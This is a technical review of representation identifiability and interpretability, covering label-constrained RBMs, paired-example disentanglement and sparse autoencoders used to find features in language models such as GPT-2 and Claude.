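- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time, provided no two features have directions that point partly the same way. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so 768 dimensions could hold at most 1,536 features.
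- *Complete or Sparse* (2026) finds that non-negative activations can also align units with features if there are exactly as many units as features and the total activity is limited. With too few units, identifiability generally fails.
- *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) concludes that a sparse description is "rigid" if one exists and the inputs are varied enough.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show that even with a fixed dictionary, different sets of active units can reconstruct the same data point. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Both descriptions use two units and reconstruct the point perfectly, so neither reconstruction error nor the number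 of active units distinguishes them.

They also prove that two training runs will find nearly the same dictionary and activations, up to order and sign, under four conditions. Both runs must reconstruct the data well. The directions active in any two inputs must together be close to perpendicular. Features must occur in varied enough combinations. For each combination, the activations must vary in all k dimensions. After the paper was accepted, the researchers checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and found that their original version of the last condition was too weak. The published correction strengthens it.

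The condition on combinations requires that, for every feature, two inputs share that feature and no other. This is doubtful for concepts that form a hierarchy. If a feature for "golden retriever" is never active without one for "dog", no two inputs can share only the "golden retriever" feature. Good reconstruction is also hard to achieve. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, the best version of Nelson and colleagues' autoencoder had a squared error of 0.001, and the sets of active units from two runs overlapped by 99.7%. On the activations of a small language model, the same version had an error of 0.148 and an overlap of 37.5%. Nelson and colleagues don't claim that the units two runs agree on are the true ones.

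### Random directions and single units

If a layer's units can be rotated without changing how well the model fits the data, a random direction in the layer should be as meaningful as a single unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a single unit, they collected the held-out images that activated it most. For a random direction v, they collected the images with the highest weighted sum of all the units' activations, using the entries of v as weights.

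On handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a lower round stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared an upper round stroke. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, gave similar results on photographs. The researchers concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, which casts doubt on the idea that networks disentangle factors into separate units.

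This comparison was made by eye on a few rows of images, using only those that produced the strongest responses. In a layer that groups similar images together, the images furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. The test can therefore show that random directions have some meaning, but not that they have as much meaning as units do.

*Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many different visual concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in a layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, then rotated the layer at random and counted again. Rotation loses no information, so a classifier could use the rotated layer exactly as well as the original. But the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation significantly reduced the number of matching concepts in both networks it examined. These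 counts are better evidence than an impression formed from rows of images, although they include only concepts that someone has labelled.

Units can be compared between networks without labelled concepts. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) trained the same image classifier from different random starting weights and matched the units of one network with those of another. The match was best with the original axes and worsened steadily as one network's axes were rotated further. If training produced randomly oriented axes, rotating them would make no difference. The units of different networks agreed more than chance would predict, but they were still far from identical.

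### What makes an axis special

In a network with only linear layers, nothing distinguishes the axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of rotating the output of one layer and having the next layer undo the rotation. An axis becomes special when some part of the model or its training treats each unit separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis.

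The ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, is a common reason that particular axes are singled out. It changes the input (1, −0.5) to (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (0.35, −1.06), and ReLU changes it to (0.35, 0). Turning the axes back gives (0.25, 0.25) instead of (1, 0), so a rotation before the ReLU changes what the network computes, even when it is undone afterwards. Sparsity penalties and the separate noise levels of a VAE's units also single out axes.

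*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation using activation functions that privilege directions other than the units' axes. After training, the activations clustered only around those directions. This is good evidence that the activation function determines where activations align, and that single units have no special status of their own.

A privileged axis doesn't have to be interpretable, however. The activation function biases training toward certain directions, but a network can still place several unrelated features on one of them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) hypothesizes that the interpretable units are those that tend to be active when the others are not. A sparsity penalty encourages a similar pattern of activity.

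## What do labels and paired examples add?

Unlabelled data can't determine which units a model learns, so one option is to give the model more information. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* distinguishes full labels for a few inputs from weaker information about the whole data set, for instance that two images share some of their factors. Labels fix in advance which factor a unit should represent, while pairs of related inputs only help to separate the factors, so someone still has to work out which factor each unit represents.

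### Gathering a label on one unit

An RBM trained without labels can still encode the information in them. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2023), in *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, trained ordinary RBMs on faces, magnetic spins, handwritten digits and protein sequences. In all four cases, simple classifiers could predict a chosen label, such as whether a face smiles, from the total inputs to the hidden units. The classifiers ranked a random example with the label above a random one without it more than 90% of the time. But the information was spread over many units. In the protein RBM, every unit correlated only weakly with the label. In the spin RBM, some correlations were stronger, but fixing the most correlated unit did not control the label of the generated samples.

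To gather the label on one unit, the researchers first use labelled examples to compute

qᵢ = ⟨uvᵢ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨vᵢ⟩

where u is the label (0 or 1), vᵢ is a pixel and the brackets denote averages. The vector q points along the difference between the average images of the two classes. During training, every hidden unit j except one must satisfy

Σᵢ qᵢwᵢⱼ = 0

A constrained unit then receives the same average input from both classes, and the researchers prove that no linear classifier can do better than guessing from such inputs. The released unit can use the direction forbidden to the others. Because the RBM still has to model both classes, information about the label concentrates in that unit.

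After each ordinary update, the program restores the constraint by subtracting from each weight vector w its component along q:

w − q(q·w)/(q·q)

Suppose the label is "wears glasses" and the images have two pixels. Pixel 1 lies on the rim of the glasses and is on in 80% of faces with glasses and 20% of those without. Pixel 2 shows light hair and is on in 60% and 30%, respectively. The difference between the class averages is (0.6, 0.3). A unit with weights (3, 1) receives an average input of 3.0 from faces with glasses and 0.9 from the others. The projection changes its weights to (0.2, −0.4), and both average inputs become −0.08.

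Many other methods train a second network to predict the label from the hidden units while the model learns to make those predictions fail, and training the two against each other can be unstable. The projection doesn't need a second network and adds little computation.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions, however. Suppose two pixels always agree in one class and always differ in the other, and each is on half the time in both. The class averages are identical, so the linear constraint has no effect, but the pair of pixels determines the label completely. The researchers therefore also tried a quadratic constraint, which requires the two classes to have the same covariances between hidden inputs. For every pair of constrained units j and k,

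Σᵢₗ Qᵢₗwᵢⱼwₗₖ = 0, with Qᵢₗ = ⟨uvᵢvₗ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨vᵢvₗ⟩

They enforce this by penalizing the square of the left-hand side. In the two-pixel case, the constrained units can connect to either pixel, but they must all connect to the same one. The layer then no longer encodes whether the pixels agree, and it also loses any other information the other pixel could have contributed.

### Flipping the released unit

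In all four tests, the researchers fixed the released unit at one value, generated samples for a while, and then flipped it. They applied the linear constraint to all the other units.

The faces came from 202,599 celebrity photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 black or white pixels. The RBM had 5,000 hidden units. Flipping the released unit changed whether a face wore glasses or, in a second RBM, whether it smiled. Just after the flip, most other features stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers constrained every unit. The faces were still recognisable but became ambiguous, with eyes that looked closed or darkened, or a mouth slightly open but not quite smiling.

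The evidence from the faces is mainly sample images. The researchers also projected the samples onto q and found two separate groups. But the released unit's weights lie roughly along q, so a switch in that unit should separate the samples on this measure almost by construction.

The spins provide a stricter test because their physics is well understood. They form a square grid on which neighbours tend to align, and at low temperatures most point the same way. The label is the direction of the majority. By symmetry, all entries of q are equal, so the weights of each constrained unit must sum to zero. The released unit learned nearly equal weights to all the spins, and flipping it reversed the majority. The other units captured local patterns. Sparse weights would have suited this task poorly, because the majority direction depends on the whole grid.

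The researchers could estimate how large the released unit's weights should be. Each spin has four neighbours, which push it towards the majority with an average strength of 4β|m|, where β is the inverse temperature and m the average spin. The constrained units produce no majority on their own, so they must cancel this push, and the released unit must restore it with a weight of about the same size. For β = 0.5 and |m| = 0.9, the weight should be 1.8. The trained weights agreed well with the estimate. The RBM also reproduced the original system's magnetization and heat capacity across the range of temperatures.

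The experiment on handwritten digits used only 0s and 1s, with 400 hidden units. Samples from an ordinary RBM rarely changed from one digit to the other. In the RBM with the released unit, flipping that unit turned a 0 into a 1 after a short transition. As a check on quality, two more RBMs, one trained on 0s and one on 1s, gave the generated digits about the same likelihood as real ones. This check is more convincing than the projection of the faces, because neither of these two RBMs depends on q.

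They then extended the method to the digits 0 to 3 by releasing three units. Turning on one unit at a time generated 1s, 2s or 3s, and turning all three off generated 0s. Because 0 has no unit of its own, someone looking for a "zero unit" could easily conclude that the network fails to represent 0.

The protein data were about 49,000 sequences of the KH domain, a part of many proteins that binds DNA or RNA. The label was whether a sequence came from a bacterium or from a eukaryote (an organism whose cells have a nucleus). Flipping the unit changed the origin that a linear classifier assigned to the generated sequences. The sequences also changed in ways that matched the typical differences between the groups. For example, position 10 is nearly always isoleucine in bacteria but may also be valine or alanine in eukaryotes. After a flip, the classifier's output changed faster than the likelihood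 stabilized, which suggests that other properties of the sequence persisted for longer.

AlphaFold, a separate program for modeling protein structure, predicts that sequences from the RBM with every unit constrained fold much like natural ones. This supports the idea that removing the label direction leaves the family's shared structure intact. The researchers report the same result for the ordinary RBM, but no such check for sequences just after a flip.

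### How few labels are enough?

The method needs labels only to estimate q, and the rest of training can use unlabelled data. To see how many are enough, the researchers compared the q computed from a small labelled sample with the q computed from all the labels. The overlap between them (the cosine of the angle) is approximately

(1 + V/(Bd²))^(−1/2)

where B is the number of labelled examples per class, d is the distance between the class averages, and V is the sum of the variances within the two classes. The estimate is better when the classes are far apart and each is fairly uniform.

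For the digits, the overlap never fell below about 0.6. If the overlap is 0.6 with one labelled image per class, the formula implies 0.92 with ten. With a very small labelled set, the generated digits were noisier, but the released unit still correlated with the digit. Ordinary RBMs trained only on the few labelled images overfitted, while the constrained RBM avoided this by also learning from the unlabelled images.

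This is an advantage when labels are expensive. But 0s and 1s have very different average images, so they are an easy case. The formula suggests that a subtle label, such as a slight change of expression, would need many more examples, because d would be small compared with the variation among faces.

### What remains in the constrained units

Units other than the released one can still carry information about the label. For the 0s and 1s, the researchers constrained every unit and trained classifiers of increasing size to recover the digit from the hidden inputs. The digit label carries about 1 bit of information. After the linear constraint, a linear classifier recovered nothing, but large enough networks recovered nearly the whole bit. After the quadratic constraint, small networks also failed, and large ones recovered well under 1 bit.

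With the linear constraint on every unit, the RBM generated blurred mixtures of 0 and 1, and the stronger quadratic constraint made the samples worse still. For the spins, the quadratic constraint removed the peak in heat capacity near the transition temperature, which the linear constraint had preserved. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues report that applying the quadratic constraint to all but one unit gave results similar to the linear constraint for the spins, so exempting one unit from it can avoid much of the loss in that case.

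Removing all information about a label can be impossible without destroying the model. For example, the data may be normally distributed, with a label that depends only on whether the vector v is longer than 1. Any weighted sum of the entries of v carries some information about its length, since a large sum implies a long vector. A layer without this information would therefore need all its weights to be zero. By contrast, when the data are normal and a linear rule assigns the labels, the linear constraint provably removes all information about the label.

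The constraint can also make the other units harder to interpret. In the example with glasses, light hair is more common among people who wear them. A unit with weights (0, 1) would respond to hair alone, but the constraint forbids it because its average input differs between the classes. The projection changes its weights to (−0.4, 0.8), so it responds to light hair *without* glasses. Flipping the released unit may also change the hair, because q contains the hair pixel as well as the rim. The label lets us name the unit, but not separate the named property from others that accompany it in the data.

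### The cost in likelihood

Constraining the weights restricts the distributions that the RBM can represent. The researchers estimated the loss in log-likelihood on test data, compared with an ordinary RBM of the same size:

| Data and label | All units constrained | One unit released |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 1 | 0.016 per pixel (30%) | 0.005 per pixel (10%) |
| Spins near the transition, majority direction | 0.18 per spin (40%) | about 0 |
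| KH domain, bacterial or eukaryotic | 0.09 per position (6%) | 0.04 per position (3%) |

The percentages are relative to the log-likelihood of the ordinary RBM. The researchers describe the losses with a released unit as small, which is fair for the spins. For the digits, a loss of 0.005 per pixel adds up to about 4 nats over 784 pixels, which makes a typical test image roughly 50 times less probable, although the generated digits still look good.

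To explain the cost, they analysed a simpler RBM. One hidden unit takes the values +1 and −1 and separates the classes, while the visible units and all the other hidden units are normally distributed. The normal units describe how examples vary within a class. Without a constraint, their weights align with the principal directions of this variation. If a direction has variance λ, in suitably scaled units, the hidden unit that covers it adds

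½(λ − 1 − log λ)

to the log-likelihood. This increases with λ when λ is above 1. The linear constraint allows the normal units to use only directions perpendicular to q. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions before the constraint, from largest to smallest, and λ₁′, λ₂′ and so on those afterwards. The Poincaré separation theorem gives

λ₁ ≥ λ₁′ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₂′ ≥ …

The constraint can't raise any of these variances, so it can't improve the fit. But it also can't lower a variance below the next one on the original list, which limits how much worse the fit can get.

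Suppose there is only one normal unit, and the variance within each class is 4 in one direction and 2 in the other. The unconstrained unit covers the first direction and contributes 0.81. If q points along the second direction, the constraint doesn't reduce this contribution. If q points along the first, the unit has to use the second and contributes only 0.15. If q is at 45 degrees to both, the available variance is 3 and the contribution is 0.45. Isolating a label therefore reduces the contribution only slightly when the property that separates the classes varies little within them. The relative reductions from this analysis matched those of the binary RBMs fairly well.

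### Matched examples in a Boltzmann machine

An experimenter may know that two photographs show the same person without having a useful label for that person's face. Reed, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Disentangle Factors of Variation with Manifold Interaction*, use such matches to train a Boltzmann machine with two groups of hidden units, h for identity and m for pose or expression. As in the model of Desjardins and colleagues, the groups multiply. Leaving out the biases, the energy is

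E = −Σ Wᵢⱼₖvᵢmⱼhₖ − Σ Pᵢⱼvᵢmⱼ − Σ Rᵢₖvᵢhₖ

so that a pose unit can affect the image differently depending on the identity units. Reed and colleagues found that training this model on images alone generally did not separate the factors well.

Training therefore uses pairs of images. For two images of the same person, the model must use the same values for the identity units, h, while each image has its own values for m. The identity units receive input from both images and can only represent what the two have in common, which leaves pose or expression to m. When exact equality is too strict, a softer version penalizes the distance between the identity units' values for the same person and pushes those for different people at least a certain distance apart. If some images have labels, the model can also include label units connected only to m.

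Reed and colleagues tested whether multiplication helps by inverting the black and white pixels in about half of the MNIST digits. Their model had one unit for the inversion and 1,000 hidden units in total. A linear classifier using the appearance units misclassified 1.84% of the digits, compared with 5.18% for an ordinary RBM with 1,000 hidden units and 2.22% for one with 4,000. An ordinary RBM needs separate features for white and black strokes, which probably explains why it requires so many more units.

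Predictions of the inversion from the same appearance units were only 50.8% accurate, about the same as guessing. Reed and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had separated inversion from shape. The later results with constrained RBMs suggest some caution, because a nonlinear classifier may still find information that a linear one can't.

On faces, they held the identity units fixed and changed the target emotion or pose, and the generated images kept the person's identity while showing the new expression or pose. They also combined the identity units from one photograph with the expression units from another. But these results concern whole groups of units, and nothing in the matching prevents units within the identity group from mixing the shape of the nose with that of the jaw.

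*Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) divides an autoencoder's hidden units into two groups. Class labels supervise one group, and a penalty on the covariance between the groups discourages the other from encoding the same class information. The second group can then represent other properties, such as handwriting style. Because covariance measures only linear dependence, nonlinear dependence between the groups can remain.

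### Pairs that differ in a few factors

The methods so far require knowing the label or what two images share, and some data sources provide this information without manual work. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) gives the example of stereo cameras, whose image pairs differ in viewpoint by a possibly unknown amount. According to the same paper, a model trained with such weak labels is generally not guaranteed to separate all the factors.

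In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove that training on pairs of images can guarantee disentangling, even if nobody knows which factors changed between the two images. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that a smooth, invertible process turns them into images, and that the images in each pair differ in a known number of factors.

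A pair of images that differ in only one factor can reveal a rotation of the units that single images can't. In the earlier example with lighting and pose, if the pose changes from 1 to −1 while the lighting stays at 1, only the pose unit changes in a model with one unit per factor. If the units are rotated by 45 degrees, both change, from (1.41, 0) to (0, −1.41).

The pairs must also be varied enough that, for each factor, one can draw two pairs where that factor is the only one that stays the same within both. If an object's colour and shape always change together, perhaps because someone replaces the whole object, the two can't be told apart from the pairs. The guarantee also requires unlimited data and a model that matches the distribution of the pairs exactly.

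The practical method, Ada-GVAE, is a small change to the β-VAE. It encodes both images and, for each unit i, computes the KL divergence δᵢ between the unit's distributions for the two images. It treats a unit as shared if δᵢ is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences. It then averages the two means and the two variances of each shared unit and uses these averages to reconstruct both images.

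If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 0.05, for example, the midpoint is about 2.5. Only the third unit keeps its separate values, so it must encode whatever differs between the images. Averaging removes any part of the difference that another unit encoded, which worsens the reconstruction, so training tends to move that part into the third unit. But if two factors change and their units have divergences of 5 and 1, the program can wrongly average the second unit as well.

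The researchers trained 6,000 models with paired examples and compared them with 9,000 trained without. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores. For each data set, the middle column shows the highest median among the six unsupervised methods.

| Data set | Best method without pairs | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 54.0% |
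| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 28.7% | 40.1% |

The improvement is large on three data sets, moderate on the robot photographs and negligible on SmallNORB, where the best unsupervised method had a higher FactorVAE score (68.0%) than the method trained on pairs (55.5%). So pairs don't guarantee clean units at this scale of training, even when the experimenter constructs them to suit the theory.

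Pairs also make it easier to choose a good run. Reconstruction error did not reliably indicate which models trained on single images had separated the factors. With averaging, a model that mixes factors has trouble reconstructing the pairs. Locatello and colleagues found that models with lower reconstruction loss tended to have higher disentanglement scores, so they could select models without labels. A β of 1 usually worked best, which suggests that training on pairs largely replaces the stronger penalty used in an unsupervised β-VAE.

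The results were best when only one factor changed and approached those of an ordinary β-VAE as more factors changed at once. Labelling the changed factor generally helped when only one had changed, but incomplete labels did harm. If the label records a change in colour but omits that the object also moved, the program averages the position units and trains the model on the false assumption that the position stayed the same.

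The learned units were also useful for prediction. The researchers trained classifiers on a biased set, such as one with only red objects, and tested them on other colours. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to do better. This is consistent with the failures on new combinations that Montero and colleagues found, because here the encoder had already seen objects of all colours, without labels, and only the classifier's training set was biased.

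All these pairs came from data sets with known factors. Even for the photographs of the robot arm, a program chose which factors to change and then looked up the matching image. Frames from an ordinary video could supply pairs without labels, but the number of factors that changed would vary between pairs, and several might always change together. The 2025 microscopy study described earlier dealt with missing labels by using artificial sprites for supervision.

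### Control or discovery

Labels push a particular unit to represent a particular property, which an independence penalty cannot do. The experimenter knows before training what the released unit is meant to represent, and can test this afterwards by flipping the unit. This is more useful than searching through hundreds of unlabelled units for a suitable one when the goal is to generate a bacterial version of a protein or change one attribute of a face.

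However, the experimenter learns little new from the released unit. Its weights roughly follow the difference between the class averages, which one can compute from the labels without training an RBM. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the unit represents the label in a prototype-like way, and they rely on the many constrained units for the detail that makes the samples realistic. Those units may contain unexpected features, but the constraint doesn't make those features easier to find or name.

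Paired examples leave more room for discovery than labels, since the experimenter can use them without knowing which factors exist. A model trained on video might separate a movement that nobody had thought to label. The pairs still limit what the model can separate, because training doesn't favor a separate unit for a factor that never changes independently of the others. To find out what an unfamiliar data set contains, someone still has to interpret the units one at a time.

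## How are sparse autoencoders used to find features inside language models?

Nobody has a list of the properties that a language model represents, so labels and matched pairs cover only the few that someone has thought of. Since 2023, researchers have looked for the rest mainly with sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. These autoencoders take the activations of a trained language model as input, whereas Makhzani and Frey's took raw images.

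A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token in every layer. Researchers run the model over a large amount of text and save the vectors from one layer, usually from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block or from the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. They train the autoencoder to reconstruct these vectors from a hidden layer in which few units are active, without changing the language model. They then propose the hidden units as the language model's features. This section uses "neurons" for the elements of the language model and "units" for those of the autoencoder.

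### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis is the main reason to expect this to work. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Most features then can't have a neuron to themselves, which would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

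The study's toy model compresses a list of features x into a few neurons and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A model with two neurons and five features of unequal importance stored more of the features when they were active less often. When they were active on most inputs, it stored the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

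Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. If a single feature is active with strength 1, Wᵀh is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU remove everything except the active feature, which comes out at 0.69. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, they largely cancel, and the output misses both and shows the feature between them at 0.31. When each feature is independently active on a tenth of the inputs, this happens on fewer than 5% of them, which is rare enough to make storing three more features worthwhile. However, neither neuron is readable. If the first feature lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds positively to three features and negatively to the other two.

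A layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits the toy model with equally important features and distinguishes partial representations, which leave out some features, from full ones. Toy models show that superposition can occur, but according to the 2022 study itself, it is very unclear what generalizes from them to real networks.

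Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training the language model itself to have sparse activations. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, they still got polysemantic neurons. They explain why with a layer that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ log 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every case, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Reconstructing activations with a squared error doesn't necessarily favor such mixing, so Bricken and colleagues turned to a separate autoencoder.

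### The autoencoder and its penalty

Their autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x is the language model's activation vector and f holds the activations of the units. Each column of W_d is one unit's direction, the pattern that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The second term is an L1 penalty because the activations can't be negative. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the same two-part loss. Training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every activation 100 times smaller and every column 100 times longer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) by fixing the length of each direction.

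Unlike the older penalty, L1 sets no target for a unit's average activation, so a unit for something found in one token in a million doesn't have to respond to other things to raise its average. On each input, L1 pushes every active unit down with the same strength λ, whatever the unit does on other inputs, so a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The ReLU also lets the penalty switch a unit off completely, while a sigmoid unit never quite reaches zero.

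Neither penalty favours a selective unit over one that is always weakly active. Summed over the data, L1 depends only on each unit's total activation, so the pressure towards selectivity comes only from the need to reconstruct x.

### Shrinkage

L1 also distorts the activations it leaves on. Suppose a unit has exactly the right direction for a feature that is present with strength 1, and λ is 0.2. Training chooses the activation f that minimises

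(1 − f)² + 0.2f

The derivative of the loss, −2(1 − f) + 0.2, is zero at f = 0.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 for perfect reconstruction at f = 1. In general, a feature of strength s comes out at s − 0.1, or at zero if s is below 0.1.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, looked for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the decoder and the choice of active units fixed and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, these activations were larger on average than those the encoder produced.

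Gao and colleagues' remedy is TopK, Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k largest activations, which makes a sparsity term in the loss unnecessary. Without that term, f in the example is 1. When they repeated their test on TopK autoencoders, the activations that gave the best reconstruction were no longer systematically larger than the encoder's.

Gated units compute whether a unit is active separately from how strongly, so a penalty on being active needn't reduce the unit's strength. A JumpReLU unit outputs its input z unchanged if z is above a learned threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.2, an input of 1 stays at 1, whereas an ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.2 would reduce it to 0.8. The jump has no useful gradient with respect to θ, so training has to approximate one. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, all these designs reconstructed activations better than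 ordinary ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity. They judged TopK, their own choice, the best overall, although gated units did about as well in one of the tests.

A TopK autoencoder uses exactly k units for every token, which is probably not ideal because some tokens carry more information than others. A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so k becomes the average number of active units per token.

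### Units that never switch on

Dead units become more common as autoencoders get larger. Under TopK, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a unit that isn't selected receives no error signal. A ReLU unit has the same problem if its input is negative for every token. The older penalty would have raised such a unit's activation back towards its target, but L1 does not.

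Bricken and colleagues check for dead units at intervals and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains the dead units to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their tests, up to 90% of units died without countermeasures, but with them only 7% were dead in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2%, 35% and 65% of units were dead in autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million units respectively, so the largest had only about 12 million working units.

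### How a language model rates an explanation

Nobody can read millions of units by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain neurons and then scored the explanations, and the same procedure works for the units of an autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues used this version:

1. Record the unit's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
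2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask for an explanation.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations. The correlation is the score.

This resembles the naming test described at the start, with a language model in place of the person. Most neurons score poorly. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and just over 1,000 of those explanations scored 0.8 or more.

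A wrong explanation can still score high. Bills and colleagues found a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scored well. Suppose a unit is active on "stop" only in such phrases, and that these make up a tenth of the word's occurrences. Five random fragments will probably not contain "stop", so the explanation predicts all ten fragments correctly and scores 1. Over a large body of text, the correlation would be only about 0.32. Gao and colleagues expect this error to get worse in larger autoencoders, whose units are more specific.

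The score also doesn't measure what the unit does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might count sentences. A low score is also ambiguous, because the explaining model may have missed the pattern.

### Units against neurons

The four founding studies differ widely in scale:

| Study | Language model | Activations | Hidden units |
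|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models | Mainly residual stream | 1,024 in the main rating test |
| Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer model | MLP block with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Residual stream, later layers | Up to 16 million |

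Cunningham and colleagues scored the interpretability of 150 units per method, comparing the sparse autoencoder's units with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, principal components and independent components. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the autoencoder's units scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage. The residual stream's own axes were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect when nothing favors those axes over other directions.

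They also listed scores for the first five units of one autoencoder, in their arbitrary order: 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4's explanations therefore still didn't predict many of the "more interpretable" units well.

Bricken and colleagues had one of their own team rate 162 units and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at several levels of activation, not only the highest. The median rating was 12 for the units and 0 for the neurons, where 0 means that he couldn't form a hypothesis and anything above 8 counts as quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used an explanation of each unit or neuron to guess which next tokens that unit or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. Since the autoencoder's training doesn't use the output of the language model being studied, the result for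 units is good evidence that they reflect something that model uses.

One sparse autoencoder unit responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. The share is 25% among tokens that activate the unit most weakly and 98% among those that activate it most strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity correlates best with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The autoencoder for a second language model, trained from a different random start, had a unit whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first.

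The structure of text alone might produce such units, whatever the language model had learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations. Many of the resulting units responded to single tokens, and the researchers found the rest hard to interpret.

### What happens when a unit changes

Setting the Arabic unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model generate Arabic text. Cunningham and colleagues also tested units in groups, with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced the activations of some units with those from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that sentence. The sparse autoencoder needed fewer replacements than principal components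 did to get equally close. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the advantage can be attributed to sparsity.

Templeton and colleagues did similar experiments on Claude, a model in commercial use. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When they fixed the unit at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another unit responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising this unit's activation made the model produce an error message for correct code, while lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

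These effects fit the units' names, which the researchers had chosen only from the inputs that activate the units. But an activation ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use, so the experiment shows what effects the direction can have, not how much the model ordinarily relies on it. The researchers had also picked these units for their clear meanings. For a fairer sample, they used automated scores to compare 100 random units with 100 random neurons, and the units were significantly more interpretable on average.

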